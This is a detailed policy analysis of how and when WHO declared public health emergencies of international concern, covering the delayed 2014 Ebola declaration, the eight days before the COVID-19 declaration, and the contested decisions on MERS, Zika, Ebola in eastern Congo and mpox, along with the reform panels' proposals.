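In 2015 the Associated Press obtained internal WHO emails and memos about the months before the declaration. Its story, published by CBS News as *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, makes it hard to believe that the epidemic surprised WHO's headquarters. In mid-April 2014 Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola specialist in WHO's African office, asked Geneva for half a dozen experienced responders in an email with the subject line "WE NEED SUPPORT". He called the known cases "the tip of an iceberg". Another official, Stella Chungong, wrote that WHO needed a drastic change of course. WHO then sent an expert, Pierre Formenty, who found patients all over Conakry with no known link to one another, which meant that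 part of the epidemic was going undetected.

WHO's public tone was calmer. In early April, its spokesman Gregory Hartl told reporters that the outbreak was no different from earlier ones and asked on Twitter whether people wanted to disrupt a region's economy over 130 cases.

On 4 June Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, told Sylvie Briand, head of the department for pandemic and epidemic diseases, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring a global emergency. Briand replied the next day that a declaration would not help to control the epidemic and might harm the countries. "It may be more effective to use other diplomatic means for now," she wrote. On 10 June Briand, Fukuda and others warned Chan in a memo that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, but added that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile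 act".

The officials had reason to worry about Guinea's government, because WHO depended on it for figures and was already quarrelling with it over them. Formenty believed that Guinea reported only confirmed cases to reassure foreigners working in its mines, though a government spokesman denied that Guinea had ever hidden the scale of the outbreak. In June WHO sent Briand to ask for more openness, and the government complained publicly that WHO was publishing conflicting numbers. The officials could reasonably fear losing what cooperation they had, but that cooperation was producing bad data, and holding back the declaration did not fix the data.

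Their second fear was economic. Briand told the AP that for a developing country an emergency declaration was "sort of a death warrant you're signing". The officials also worried about the pilgrimage to Mecca that October, since new Saudi restrictions on pilgrims could have become a political problem for Guinea, which is mostly Muslim. The economic fear was realistic, because more than 40 countries did restrict travel or trade beyond WHO's advice. But it justifies waiting only if the outbreak is likely to end without a declaration. Otherwise waiting postpones the restrictions until the epidemic is larger and other countries are more frightened.

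In June some officials probably did expect the outbreak to end that way. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small, and WHO was also dealing with MERS and with the polio emergency Chan had declared in May.

WHO denied the AP's account. A spokesperson said that "political considerations did not play a role", according to BuzzFeed News' *WHO*, but did not answer detailed questions. The denial does not fit the June memo or the findings of the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, which listed among the causes of the delay WHO's concerns about challenging governments, its worries about trade and the earlier criticism over H1N1. Chan declined to be interviewed by the AP, so her reasoning is less clear than that of her staff. She had said publicly that the first sign of a possible global emergency came in late July, when a fatally ill consultant flew from Liberia to Nigeria. The memo had warned her about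 spread to three more countries six weeks earlier.

### Two panels and their remedies

Chan appointed the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel in March 2015 at the request of WHO's Executive Board. In its first report, that May, the panel said it was "still unclear" why the warnings of May to July 2014 had not led to an adequate response, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). The panel was firmer in its final report, calling the delays in declaring a PHEIC "significant and unjustifiable" and saying that the "independent and courageous decision-making" required of the Director-General and WHO's staff had been absent in the early months.

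The panel found that experienced staff had sent warnings from the field and from headquarters, but that either the warnings never reached senior leaders or the leaders failed to see their significance. The leaked memo suggests instead that, at least in June, the warning reached Chan along with an argument against acting on it.

In November 2015 a second group, of 19 experts convened by the Harvard Global Health Institute and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), published a review. The group, chaired by Peter Piot, who had helped to discover the Ebola virus, had no ties to WHO's governing bodies and was blunter. According to LSHTM's *Independent panel of global experts calls for critical reforms to prevent future pandemics* (2015), Ashish Jha, one of the group's co-chairs, called the delay in sounding the alarm "the most egregious failure" and said that people at WHO had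 known by spring that the outbreak was getting out of control.

The two groups agreed about the delay but wanted different changes to the power to declare.

| | Ebola Interim Assessment Panel | Harvard–LSHTM panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who declares | The Director-General, as before | A standing committee with political protection |
| Levels of alert | A new level below the PHEIC | No such proposal among its ten recommendations |
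| Help for countries that report early | Insurance against economic losses | Fast emergency funds and compensation for losses |
| Pressure on governments | Possible sanctions for unjustified travel and trade restrictions | Public lists of countries that report late |

The Interim Assessment Panel thought that a yes-or-no decision made the Director-General wait too long. It proposed an intermediate alert that would bring in other countries earlier, with the Emergency Committee starting work at that stage. The panel also wanted deadlines for these decisions and a list of experts WHO had already cleared. WHO passed the proposal for an intermediate alert to a review committee. In 2024, countries added a level above the PHEIC instead.

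Although attractive, an intermediate alert might not have helped in June 2014. Officials who thought that even convening a committee might look hostile would have objected to such an alert for the same reason, unless WHO issued them so often that no government took offence.

In *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015), the Harvard–LSHTM panel proposed moving the decision from the Director-General to a "transparent and politically protected" Standing Emergency Committee. This addresses the pressures in the emails more directly, because a Director-General has to keep working with the governments that a declaration may offend. Lower-level staff face this pressure too. Oyewale Tomori, a former WHO employee who served on the Ebola Emergency Committee, told the AP that WHO tended to reward staff who deferred to local authorities. A standing committee would not depend on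 those staff for its existence, and if it could set its own agenda, it could have met in June without an invitation.

It might not be bolder, though. In 2009 the advisers on H1N1 themselves wanted to be certain before supporting phase 6. Dividing the responsibility among many people would also make it harder to hold anyone accountable for waiting.

### The argument that the declaration is the wrong focus

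David Fidler, a law professor who sat on the Harvard–LSHTM panel, thought the Interim Assessment Panel had misdescribed the problem. In *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations*, Fidler (2015) pointed out that a Director-General who is not ready to declare a PHEIC can still convene the Emergency Committee, which alerts other countries. Chan had convened the committee on MERS nine times without declaring a PHEIC. Fidler complained that the panel had not explained why she did not convene one for Ebola before August. The leaked memo partly explains the delay, since her staff had advised her that a meeting carried nearly the same diplomatic risk as a declaration.

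Fidler is right about the law, and a committee meeting in June would have had little downside. It is less clear that raising the alarm in some other way would have been enough. MSF gave public warnings in March and June, and WHO itself called the outbreak unprecedented in April, but no large international response followed. WHO also played down the outbreak at about the same time, which weakened its own warning, so the April episode is weak evidence of what a clear and consistent warning could have done.

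The declaration did not immediately produce that response either. The largest commitments came in September, when the UN Security Council called the epidemic a threat to international peace and security, the United States sent about 3,000 military personnel, and the UN set up a special Ebola mission. According to *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines in the current global health regime*, governments acted because they realised that Ebola could easily spread beyond Africa. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola work, told the AP that WHO had hoped the declaration would bring staff and money, but people reacted by restricting travel.

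WHO also lacked the means to lead a response. It had cut nearly two-thirds of its emergency response unit before the epidemic, according to *Toward a Common Secure Future* (Gostin, Tomori and colleagues, 2016). Countries' fixed dues supplied less than a quarter of its budget, donors had earmarked most of the rest, and it had no core funds for emergencies. Some of the managers it sent to Conakry had no idea how to handle an Ebola epidemic, according to MSF's head of mission in Guinea. In its defence, WHO said that people confuse the declaration with its work on the ground, which had begun in March.

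This shortage helps explain why the response was poor, but it is a weak excuse for the late declaration. A PHEIC is meant to bring in staff and money from elsewhere, and an organisation short of both needs that help sooner. The late declaration was one of several causes of delay, and removing it would have taken the fewest resources, since declaring in June required no new laboratory, clinic or budget.

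### What an earlier response would have prevented

Total reported cases roughly quadrupled from a little over 425 in early June, when staff in Africa proposed a declaration, to 1,711 by 4 August. A treatment programme of the same size would have faced a much smaller epidemic in early June than in early August. Estimating how many lives an earlier response would have saved requires a model.

In *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone* (2015), Adam Kucharski and colleagues at LSHTM used a model to estimate how transmission changed in 12 districts between June 2014 and February 2015. They then calculated how many more people would have caught Ebola without the treatment beds added during the response. In the model, beds reduce transmission because patients in them no longer infect people at home. They estimated that the extra beds averted 56,600 cases in Sierra Leone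 by early February 2015, with a plausible range of 48,300 to 84,500, and that opening the same beds a month earlier would have averted another 12,500. These figures include unreported cases.

The calculation moves the beds to an earlier date and assumes that the rest of the response would have gone much as it did. That is a strong assumption, because people also changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and they might have done so later if the epidemic had looked smaller. Ebola models could be badly wrong about such changes. In September 2014 the CDC projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have up to 1.4 million cases by the following January if conditions did not change, but they did.

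Kucharski's estimate is also about treatment beds, which a declaration doesn't itself provide. For a PHEIC in early July to have averted those 12,500 cases, governments would have had to pledge money, build clinics and recruit staff a month earlier too. They might have moved more slowly in July, before the case in Nigeria had frightened them. On the other hand, a declaration in June could have brought the beds forward by more than a month. The 12,500 figure is best read as the number of cases that would have been averted in one country if the beds had been available a month earlier. Nobody knows how much sooner an earlier declaration would have made them available.

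### The emergency programme and the contingency fund

*The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*, a later review, reports that four high-level panels reviewed the international response. All four blamed the failure to contain the outbreak partly on WHO's slowness and recommended a single centre for emergencies within WHO. In July 2016 WHO set up its Health Emergencies Programme, with an independent committee to oversee it. The programme was short of money from the start. By April 2016 WHO had received $140 million of the additional $494 million it had budgeted for the programme.

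The World Health Assembly also agreed in May 2015 to create a contingency fund so that WHO could start work on an outbreak before donors pledged money. The target was $100 million, the amount the Fineberg committee had recommended after H1N1. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General wanted $300 million.

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility offered quick money to the poorest countries, partly to encourage their governments to report outbreaks early. During COVID-19 it announced payments of about $196 million to 64 countries. Critics called this too little and too late, and the Bank decided not to repeat the scheme. Bezruki and Moon (2021), in *Always fighting the last war?*, concluded that for most countries the incentives to report or conceal an outbreak had hardly changed since Ebola, and that WHO's funding was still unstable. The Director-General also still held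 the power to declare a PHEIC.

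## COVID-19 and the declaration of 30 January 2020

Tedros, who succeeded Chan in 2017, held that power when a new coronavirus began to spread in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019. He declared a PHEIC on 30 January 2020, eight days after his Emergency Committee first met and failed to agree on one. Critics have argued about those eight days ever since, but an earlier declaration might have changed less than they imply. Most governments did little until the middle of March, after WHO had started calling the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal meaning under the IHR at the time.

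### From the first patients to the first meeting

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021) contains the most detailed chronology. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the review. It drew on WHO's internal documents and interviews in China and elsewhere.

Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in December 2019. Later tests found COVID-19 in 41 patients who had entered hospital between 16 December and 2 January. The city's health commission warned hospitals on 30 December. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from a query by Taiwan's disease control agency, a post on the outbreak-tracking site ProMED, and a public bulletin that its China office spotted. On 2 January the Wuhan Institute of Virology sequenced almost all of the virus's genome, and on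 5 January WHO alerted all governments.

The detection delay, from the first of those hospital admissions to the sequencing, was short at 17 days, although the virus had probably been spreading for some time before the admissions. The decision delay, from the sequencing to the PHEIC, was 28 days, compared with two days for H1N1 and 139 for Ebola in West Africa.

The Emergency Committee did not meet for the first 20 of those 28 days. Tedros could have convened it sooner, but an earlier meeting might well have ended without a declaration too. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, and Chinese experts did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. The Independent Panel argued that WHO could have told countries to assume such spread from the start, since respiratory viruses usually spread that way. WHO had warned only that it was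 possible, and could have given stronger advice without a declaration.

### The divided committee

| Date | Event | China | Other countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 January 2020 | The Committee meets and advises against a PHEIC | 309 cases, 6 deaths | 4 cases in 3 countries |
| 23 January | The Committee meets again, with the same result | 571 cases, 17 deaths | 7 cases in 4 countries |
| 30 January | Tedros declares a PHEIC | 7,711 cases, 170 deaths | 83 cases in 18 countries |
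| 4 February | Tedros briefs member states | 20,471 cases, 425 deaths | 176 cases in 24 countries |
| 12 February | Two weeks after the declaration | 44,730 cases, 1,114 deaths | 441 cases in 24 countries, 1 death |

The January figures for China cover the mainland only. Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan had one case between them in the first count, three in the second and 25 in the third. The figures for the first meeting come from WHO's *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) of 22 January, which used data from 21 January. Other tallies differ slightly. For example, the Independent Panel counted 98 cases abroad on the day of the declaration.

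The Committee, chaired by Didier Houssin, met by teleconference on 22 January. Its members had "divergent views" on whether the outbreak was a PHEIC (WHO, 2020). They advised that it was not, but that the situation was urgent and they should meet again within days. The Chinese authorities then announced new containment measures in Wuhan, and Tedros recalled the members for the following afternoon. Chinese officials told them that case numbers were rising and that public transport had been closed in Wuhan and nearby cities. The members were still divided, and their advice did not change.

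Several members thought it too early to declare a PHEIC because of its "restrictive and binary nature". "Restrictive" presumably refers to the travel and trade barriers that tend to follow a declaration. The Committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, as the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel had done in 2015. Durrheim, Gostin and Moodley (2020), in *When does a major outbreak become a Public Health Emergency*, add that the Committee said it lacked key facts from China. Tedros accepted the advice, describing the outbreak as an emergency in China that had "not yet become a global health emergency".

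That phrase sets a stricter test than the IHR do. On 23 January the Committee told all countries to expect imported cases and prepare to contain them. This came close to conceding that the virus posed a risk to other countries and that a joint response might be needed. A new virus that was spreading between people and had already reached other countries was surely also an extraordinary event.

The Independent Panel also concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It said this just after listing the Annex 2 questions, which govern notification rather than declaration, so its legal reasoning is somewhat loose. The conclusion also holds under the PHEIC definition, however.

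### What the Committee could have known

By 22 January, 16 health workers in Wuhan had caught the virus. According to the next day's WHO situation report, fewer than 15% of the new cases in the previous week had visited the market that investigators first suspected, so the outbreak no longer depended on it. The report also described family clusters in Guangdong province, far from Wuhan, that included people with no reported travel to the city. It recorded about a quarter of confirmed patients as seriously ill. The Committee also saw a preliminary estimate that each infected person passed the virus to between 1.4 and 2.5 others, enough for an epidemic to keep growing.

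The same situation report included two estimates of the total number of cases, including those that testing had missed. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 4,000 people in Wuhan had developed symptoms by 18 January (range 1,000 to 9,700). A second group, led by Matteo Chinazzi, estimated about 4,050 infections by 20 January. Laboratories had confirmed only 270 cases in the city by 21 January. Both estimates were uncertain, but even the low end of the Imperial range was more than three times the confirmed count.

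There were good reasons to be unsure how far the virus would spread, though not to deny that there was a risk. All the known cases abroad were in people who had travelled from Wuhan, and none of them was known to have passed the virus on. WHO had received few reports of hospital outbreaks, which had been prominent in SARS and MERS. China's containment measures might also have worked.

WHO's situation reports of 23, 24 and 25 January rated the global risk as "moderate", an error it later corrected. By 30 January its published rating was "high". For a few days, while governments were deciding how seriously to take the outbreak, WHO had declined to declare an emergency and was reporting a moderate risk to the world.

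Some critics suspect that politics played a part. Pielke points out in *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice* that national governments employed at least half of the 19 people listed as Committee members, although WHO forbids its advisers to take instructions from governments. He also cites a suggestion by the health policy researcher Clare Wenham and colleagues that representatives of member states may have pushed against a declaration. That is possible, but nobody has produced evidence comparable to the internal emails from 2014. As in 2009, secrecy makes even an honest decision hard to defend, because outsiders cannot tell political pressure from ordinary caution. They do not even know whether the Committee holds formal votes.

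### What had changed by 30 January

Tedros travelled to China between the meetings and reconvened the Committee on his return. According to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020), members now agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, citing the growth in cases and the number of countries affected. Five of WHO's six regions had reported cases within a month. Outside China, 83 people were known to have the virus, seven of whom had not been to China, and it had spread between people in three countries. Only one of the 83 was severely ill, and none had died.

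Confirmed cases in mainland China had increased 25-fold since the first meeting. Much of that increase must have come from tests detecting infections that already existed by then, since modellers had estimated about 4,000 in Wuhan alone by 20 January. The important new development was that the virus was spreading between people outside China. This strengthened the case for a PHEIC, but the rules had not required the Committee to wait for it.

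The Committee believed it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries found and isolated cases early, traced their contacts and kept people apart in proportion to the risk. It recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. It also praised China at length and asked people to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". That wording addressed the strong fear among WHO officials in 2014 that a declaration would look hostile. It may also have made the announcement sound less alarming to everyone else.

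Whether this was slow depends on the comparison. *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic* credits WHO with sounding the alarm well before the pandemic spread widely. At the time of the declaration, only six places outside mainland China had reported more than ten cases. By contrast, WHO received its first report of SARS in February 2003, about three months after the first cases. But Durrheim and his co-authors concluded that little had improved since Ebola. WHO was much faster than it had been with Ebola in 2014, but it declared the PHEIC at least eight days after the evidence justified one.

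### The lost month of February

In its May 2021 report, the Independent Panel criticised the procedure and governments' subsequent response equally. It called the notification and declaration procedures "much too slow" and the IHR "a conservative instrument" that constrained rapid action, because the rules on verification, confidentiality and thresholds move more slowly than a respiratory virus spreads. Most governments did not respond forcefully to the PHEIC, and the Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" in which they could still have curtailed the epidemic.

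The review gives two reasons for this inaction. Many governments did not grasp the threat or know how to respond, and waiting seemed less damaging than acting while the severity of the disease was uncertain. The second reason also shaped the Committee's decision on 22 January. For a single government, closing schools or quarantining travellers does immediate and visible damage, while the damage from waiting comes later and may turn out to be small.

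A minority of countries did act. The Independent Panel compared policies in 28 countries, chosen to include the lowest, middling and highest death rates, and found that countries that recognised the threat early and responded comprehensively fared much better than those that waited. China, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam all pursued what the Panel called aggressive containment. Several Asian governments had built new agencies and chains of command after SARS. The comparison cannot separate the effect of early action from other differences between the countries, such as public trust in government or control over borders.

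The committee that reviewed the IHR after COVID-19 also reported in 2021, and it emphasized weak national responses more than the timing of the declaration. It doubted that extra alert levels would have helped. Its argument is persuasive for February, when most governments had not responded even though WHO had already raised its highest alarm. A milder alarm a week earlier would hardly have led them to do more. The committee's doubt is slightly at odds with its own proposal of a lower-level notice for events short of a PHEIC, though such a notice could still be useful in other outbreaks.

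Missing laboratories and plans only partly explain weak responses, because a government can have excellent laboratories and still decide to wait. Countries gave themselves an average of 64 out of 100 for the capacities that the IHR require, but the Independent Panel found that neither these scores nor outside rankings predicted how well countries coped. The United States came top of the Global Health Security Index, an academic ranking of preparedness, and did badly. The rankings left out political leadership, trust and the ability to adapt quickly.

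Durrheim, Gostin and Moodley took the opposite view on alert levels. They proposed splitting the PHEIC into three, each with measurable criteria and its own list of actions:

- Level 1 for a high-risk outbreak in one country that could spread abroad.
- Level 2 when several countries have imported cases and limited local spread.
- Level 3 when several countries have large clusters and continuing local transmission.

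Under this scheme, WHO could have declared level 1 on 22 January without claiming that the emergency was already global, which might have won over the committee members who disliked a yes-or-no choice. It would probably have raised the alert to level 2 by the end of the month. The scheme is therefore a plausible way to get a hesitant committee to warn governments sooner, but it would do much less to make governments act on the warning unless they had agreed beforehand what to do at each level.

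### Why governments reacted to the word "pandemic"

On 11 March, 41 days after declaring the PHEIC, WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic, with about 118,000 cases reported in 114 countries. The announcement created no new legal status or duty, because the IHR then in force did not use the word "pandemic". WHO had used it mostly in its guidance on influenza. According to the Independent Panel, people increasingly called for WHO to use the word during February, apparently without understanding that WHO had already issued its highest level of alert.

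The confusion is understandable because "pandemic" is an ordinary word that suggests a disease everywhere, including at home, and after 2009 it was familiar from influenza plans. "Public health emergency of international concern" suggests something happening in another country. The legal term also covered very different events. On 30 January 2020, PHEICs were already in force for polio and for Ebola in eastern Congo, and neither had required most governments to change anything at home, so a third gave them little reason to think their own hospitals were in danger. The 2024 amendments added a pandemic emergency level to try to clear up this confusion.

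In May 2020 Clift suggested studying which of the two announcements did more to make governments act. Some of the best evidence comes from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a database that records government policies in 20 areas, including school closures, contact tracing and stay-at-home orders. The researchers combine the closure and containment measures into a stringency index from 0 to 100. *A year of living distantly* used these data to follow policy changes over the pandemic's first year.

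At the beginning of March, a month after the PHEIC, 90% of countries scored between 0 and 25. By the end of March, 90% scored between 45 and 95. The shift came in the third and fourth weeks, just after WHO's March announcement. Governments tightened their rules at nearly the same time regardless of the local situation, and most countries had not yet recorded a death from COVID-19.

These figures show that the PHEIC did not lead to widespread closures within a month. They are weaker evidence that the word "pandemic" caused the closures that followed. *Using the Public Health and Social Measures Severity Index*, a paper on government measures in WHO's European region, states in its introduction that the pandemic announcement "galvanized most governments", but it did not test this claim. Italy had put its whole population under lockdown two days before the announcement, and television viewers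 around the world could see its hospitals filling up. Governments may have reacted to Italy, to WHO or to each other. The lack of local deaths in most countries suggests that they were reacting to something outside their borders, but it doesn't show which of these influences mattered most.

The index can also understate what countries did in February. A country that spent the month testing travellers and tracing contacts was doing what the Committee had asked, yet it could score low because it had closed very little. But the comparison of 28 countries suggests that such countries were a minority, so the overall finding of a slow response still holds.

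### What eight days could have changed

Suppose Tedros had declared the PHEIC on 22 January, eight days earlier. If governments respond at a fixed interval after a declaration, the mid-March closures would have come in early March, preventing a great many infections in a fast-growing epidemic. If governments respond to visible illness, the example of other countries or the word "pandemic", the closures would have come in mid-March anyway. The simultaneous turn in March fits this second possibility much better. Most governments had otherwise ignored the declaration, so it is hard to believe that they timed their closures by it.

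The governments that moved quickest didn't wait for a declaration either. Thailand and South Korea were screening travellers from Wuhan from 3 January, and Japan had set up coordination across government by 16 January, according to the WHO report of 22 January. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a vaccine funder created after the West African Ebola epidemic, was supporting its first COVID-19 vaccine candidates by 20 January. An earlier PHEIC could have helped only those who would have acted on a declaration but not on the news from Wuhan, and there seem to have been few of them.

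Durrheim and his co-authors raise a different possibility, that a delay lulls governments and donors into thinking that no special effort is needed. The refusal to declare a PHEIC on 23 January may have had this effect for a week. But the PHEIC was declared on 30 January, and most governments still waited until March to act, so the refusal cannot explain much of their inaction.

An earlier declaration might still have brought smaller benefits. It would have come just before the Chinese New Year holiday, when very large numbers of people travel, although China closed off Wuhan on 23 January without one. Health ministries might also have ordered protective equipment sooner. By early February Tedros was warning of four-to-six-month delays for masks and protective suits, and buyers who ordered a week earlier would have been nearer the front of the queue. But total supply would have grown only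 if manufacturers had also expanded production sooner.

Countries had far more time to act in February than in those eight days. On 12 February, two weeks after the declaration, WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) listed only 441 cases and one death outside China. By acting then, many countries could probably have had smaller and later first waves, as the early responders did. The Independent Panel went further and believed that aggressive containment at this stage could have forestalled the pandemic. That may be too hopeful, because containment would have had to work nearly everywhere at once, and countries at first tested mainly people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan, so they were likely to miss local spread.

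Declaring the PHEIC eight days earlier would have mattered more only if governments had decided in advance what they would do when WHO declared one. The vaccine contracts tied to phase 6 in 2009 had worked that way. The Independent Panel found that in January 2020 there was no international system to release supplies and money when a PHEIC was declared. Each government had to work out for itself what the declaration required, and most took until March.

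## Disputed decisions on MERS, Zika, Ebola in eastern Congo and mpox

The Emergency Committee that split over COVID-19 in January 2020 had little useful precedent, because earlier committees had interpreted the same three conditions differently. The MERS committee met ten times and never advised declaring an emergency, while the Zika committee advised declaring one based on a suspicion. The committee on Ebola in eastern Congo declined three times to advise a declaration before changing its mind. In 2022, Tedros declared an emergency for mpox although most of his advisers opposed it.

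| Event | First meeting | Committee's advice | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MERS | 9 July 2013 | No PHEIC, over ten meetings | No declaration |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | PHEIC | PHEIC the same day |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 October 2018 | Against three times, then for | PHEIC on 17 July 2019 |
| Mpox, 2022 | 23 June 2022 | Against in June, divided in July | PHEIC on 23 July 2022 |
| Mpox, 2024 | 14 August 2024 | PHEIC | PHEIC the same day |

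### MERS: ten meetings and no emergency

MERS is caused by a coronavirus related to the SARS virus, and it kills about a third of people with a confirmed infection. WHO received the first notification on 22 September 2012, and Chan convened a Committee about ten months later (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020, *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*). The members wanted more information at their first meeting, so they met again eight days later. They continued to meet until September 2015.

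By then the event seemed to meet at least two of the three conditions. Many countries had reported cases, and South Korea's 2015 outbreak, the largest outside the Middle East, had 186 confirmed cases and 38 deaths. At its last meeting the Committee wrote that countries would "remain at significant risk for further outbreaks" and that sectors had to work together internationally. But the Committee never called MERS extraordinary, even though the virus was new to science.

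The Committee's statements do give reasons for not declaring a PHEIC over MERS. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein, 2025) cites two of them: nobody had established that the virus was spreading from person to person, and later outbreaks seemed largely confined to hospitals and clinics. The first is accurate only if it means sustained spread, since patients in South Korea plainly infected one another. With that correction, both were good reasons to think MERS would not become a pandemic, and it didn't. They were weaker reasons to deny a PHEIC, which requires only a risk to other countries.

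### Zika: an emergency declared on a suspicion

Mosquitoes spread Zika, and most people who catch it have a mild illness or no symptoms. In late 2015 doctors in Brazil began to see more babies with microcephaly, an abnormally small head, in places where Zika was circulating. The Pan American Health Organization and WHO issued an alert about neurological disorders in areas with Zika. The Committee first met two months later, and Chan declared a PHEIC that day.

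Twenty-five countries in the Americas had reported Zika by then. The emergency was the cluster of neurological disorders and their possible link to Zika, not the virus alone. The Committee knew that the virus and the disorders had appeared together in Brazil, and that French Polynesia had seen a similar cluster after a Zika outbreak, but nobody had yet shown that Zika caused the disorders.

In April 2016, about ten weeks after the declaration, the CDC reviewed the evidence and concluded that Zika infection in pregnancy does cause microcephaly and other serious brain defects. WHO later estimated that 5% to 15% of babies born to infected mothers have complications. In November the Committee advised ending the PHEIC, partly because research had established the link and the disease now needed a long-term programme.

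Zika is the best example in the record of a declaration made before there was proof. Pregnant women needed a warning immediately, and the declaration mainly called for research, surveillance and mosquito control, with no restrictions on travel or trade. If the suspected link between Zika and birth defects had turned out to be a coincidence, the declaration would have done little harm. But one correct suspicion is little evidence of how often such suspicions are correct, and a declaration that leads countries to close their borders would be harder to justify on the same evidence.

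The two Committees also responded to missing knowledge in opposite ways. The Zika Committee cited "considerable gaps in knowledge" as a reason for declaring an emergency, whereas the MERS Committee asked for more information and waited. Both responses can be sensible. The Zika Committee did not know whether a virus already in 25 countries was damaging unborn children, while the MERS Committee did not know whether a virus that spread poorly would start to spread well. But neither Committee said when uncertainty should count for a declaration and when it should count against one.

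### Ebola in eastern Congo: the argument from "no added benefit"

The Democratic Republic of the Congo notified WHO of an Ebola outbreak in its conflict-ridden east on 1 August 2018. Tedros declared a PHEIC 350 days later. The decision delay was two and a half times as long as in West Africa, and it came after four panels had criticised WHO for being slow.

When the Committee first met, in October 2018, there had been 216 cases and 139 deaths. By the fourth meeting, in July 2019, there had been 2,501 cases and 1,668 deaths, as Durrheim and colleagues report. The outbreak eventually reached about 3,470 cases, so more than 70% came before the declaration, compared with about 6% in West Africa.

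At its first two meetings the Committee saw a high risk of spread within Congo and the region, but thought the virus was unlikely to travel beyond the bordering countries. This was an odd reason not to declare a PHEIC, because spread to a bordering country is international spread. In June 2019 infected people crossed into Uganda. The Committee then acknowledged that these cases "constitute international spread of disease", called the outbreak extraordinary and asked the international community to "step up funding and support". These statements nearly matched the definition of a PHEIC, but the Committee concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three conditions.

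The June statement gives another explanation. The members had debated at length how a declaration would affect the response and what unintended consequences it might have, and they doubted that formal temporary recommendations would improve the work already under way. This argument has merit, because WHO and Congo's government were already running a large response with an effective vaccine. A declaration would not itself bring WHO any money. It might well lead neighbours to close borders, as many countries had done in 2014, which would hurt traders and push travellers onto unmonitored paths.

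The legal objection is that the definition's three conditions are all about the event, and none concerns whether declaring an emergency would help. Mullen and colleagues argue that the IHR give the Committee no authority to weigh political and social consequences, and that WHO should deal with unjustified travel and trade barriers separately. *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, makes the related complaint that WHO failed to properly interpret and apply its member states' rules during COVID-19.

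The text asks whether an event potentially requires a coordinated international response. An outbreak that already has one and needs more of it surely meets that test, so a defender of the Committee can't rely on the response already in progress. The objection to considering trade and travel is slightly too strong, though. Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider the risk of interference with international traffic, so an alarm's effects on trade and travel have some bearing on the Director-General's decision. They are more clearly outside the Committee's task, which is to say whether the event is a PHEIC.

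The change by July was a confirmed case in Goma, a city of two million that the Committee called a gateway to the rest of the country and the world. Hemmat and colleagues point out that the announcement also urged the world "to take notice and redouble our efforts". Drawing attention is not among the conditions for a declaration either. The expected effect of a declaration was therefore a reason against declaring in June and a reason for declaring in July.

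Durrheim and colleagues write that money and international attention increased at the time of the declaration and that this led to a major fall in cases. The timing fits, but the outbreak had already lasted a year and vaccination continued throughout, so cases might have declined anyway. Their evidence casts doubt on the June prediction that a declaration would bring no added benefit, but it isn't enough to measure the benefit. They also think the outbreak had met the conditions for a declaration by the second meeting. It had probably met them at the first, judging by the Committee's own account of the regional risk.

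### Mpox in 2022: overruling the Committee

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, causes fever and a painful rash. Doctors first recorded a human case in 1970, and for decades the disease mostly affected children in Central and West Africa who caught it from animals. In May 2022 it began to spread quickly in Europe and the Americas, mainly through sex between men. A branch of the virus called clade IIb caused this epidemic, according to the *ASPHER Public Health Emergencies Task Force Statement on MPOX* (Sheek-Hussein, Bauernfeind and colleagues, 2024).

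At its first meeting, in June, the Committee noted that mpox was spreading in countries with no earlier outbreaks, but few patients were severely ill or in hospital. It advised against a PHEIC. The members still disagreed when they met again in July. Tedros told reporters that nine had opposed a declaration and six had supported it, and he declared the emergency anyway. No Director-General had overruled a Committee on a declaration before.

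Tedros had the stronger case under the definition. Mpox had rarely spread internationally before, but it was now spreading in a new way in about 75 countries, and stopping it required those countries to share vaccines and information. Severity is not one of the three conditions, so the low death toll did not rule out an emergency. Some opponents also worried that declaring one would stigmatise gay and bisexual men. That concern was humane, but like the fear of border closures in Congo, it was about the consequences of a declaration, not whether the outbreak met the definition.

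The episode shows one advantage of leaving the final decision to a single official. A cautious majority could not stop a declaration, and everyone knew whom to blame if it proved unwise. WHO also published the arguments on both sides, condition by condition, so outsiders could judge the disagreement. They could not do that in 2009 or for most of the decisions in between.

### Africa CDC declares first

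The 2022 emergency did little for the countries where mpox had been present longest. Wealthy countries vaccinated people at risk, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the centre of the disease, had no vaccine. WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, a year in which cases in Congo increased and a new variant appeared that also spread through sex.

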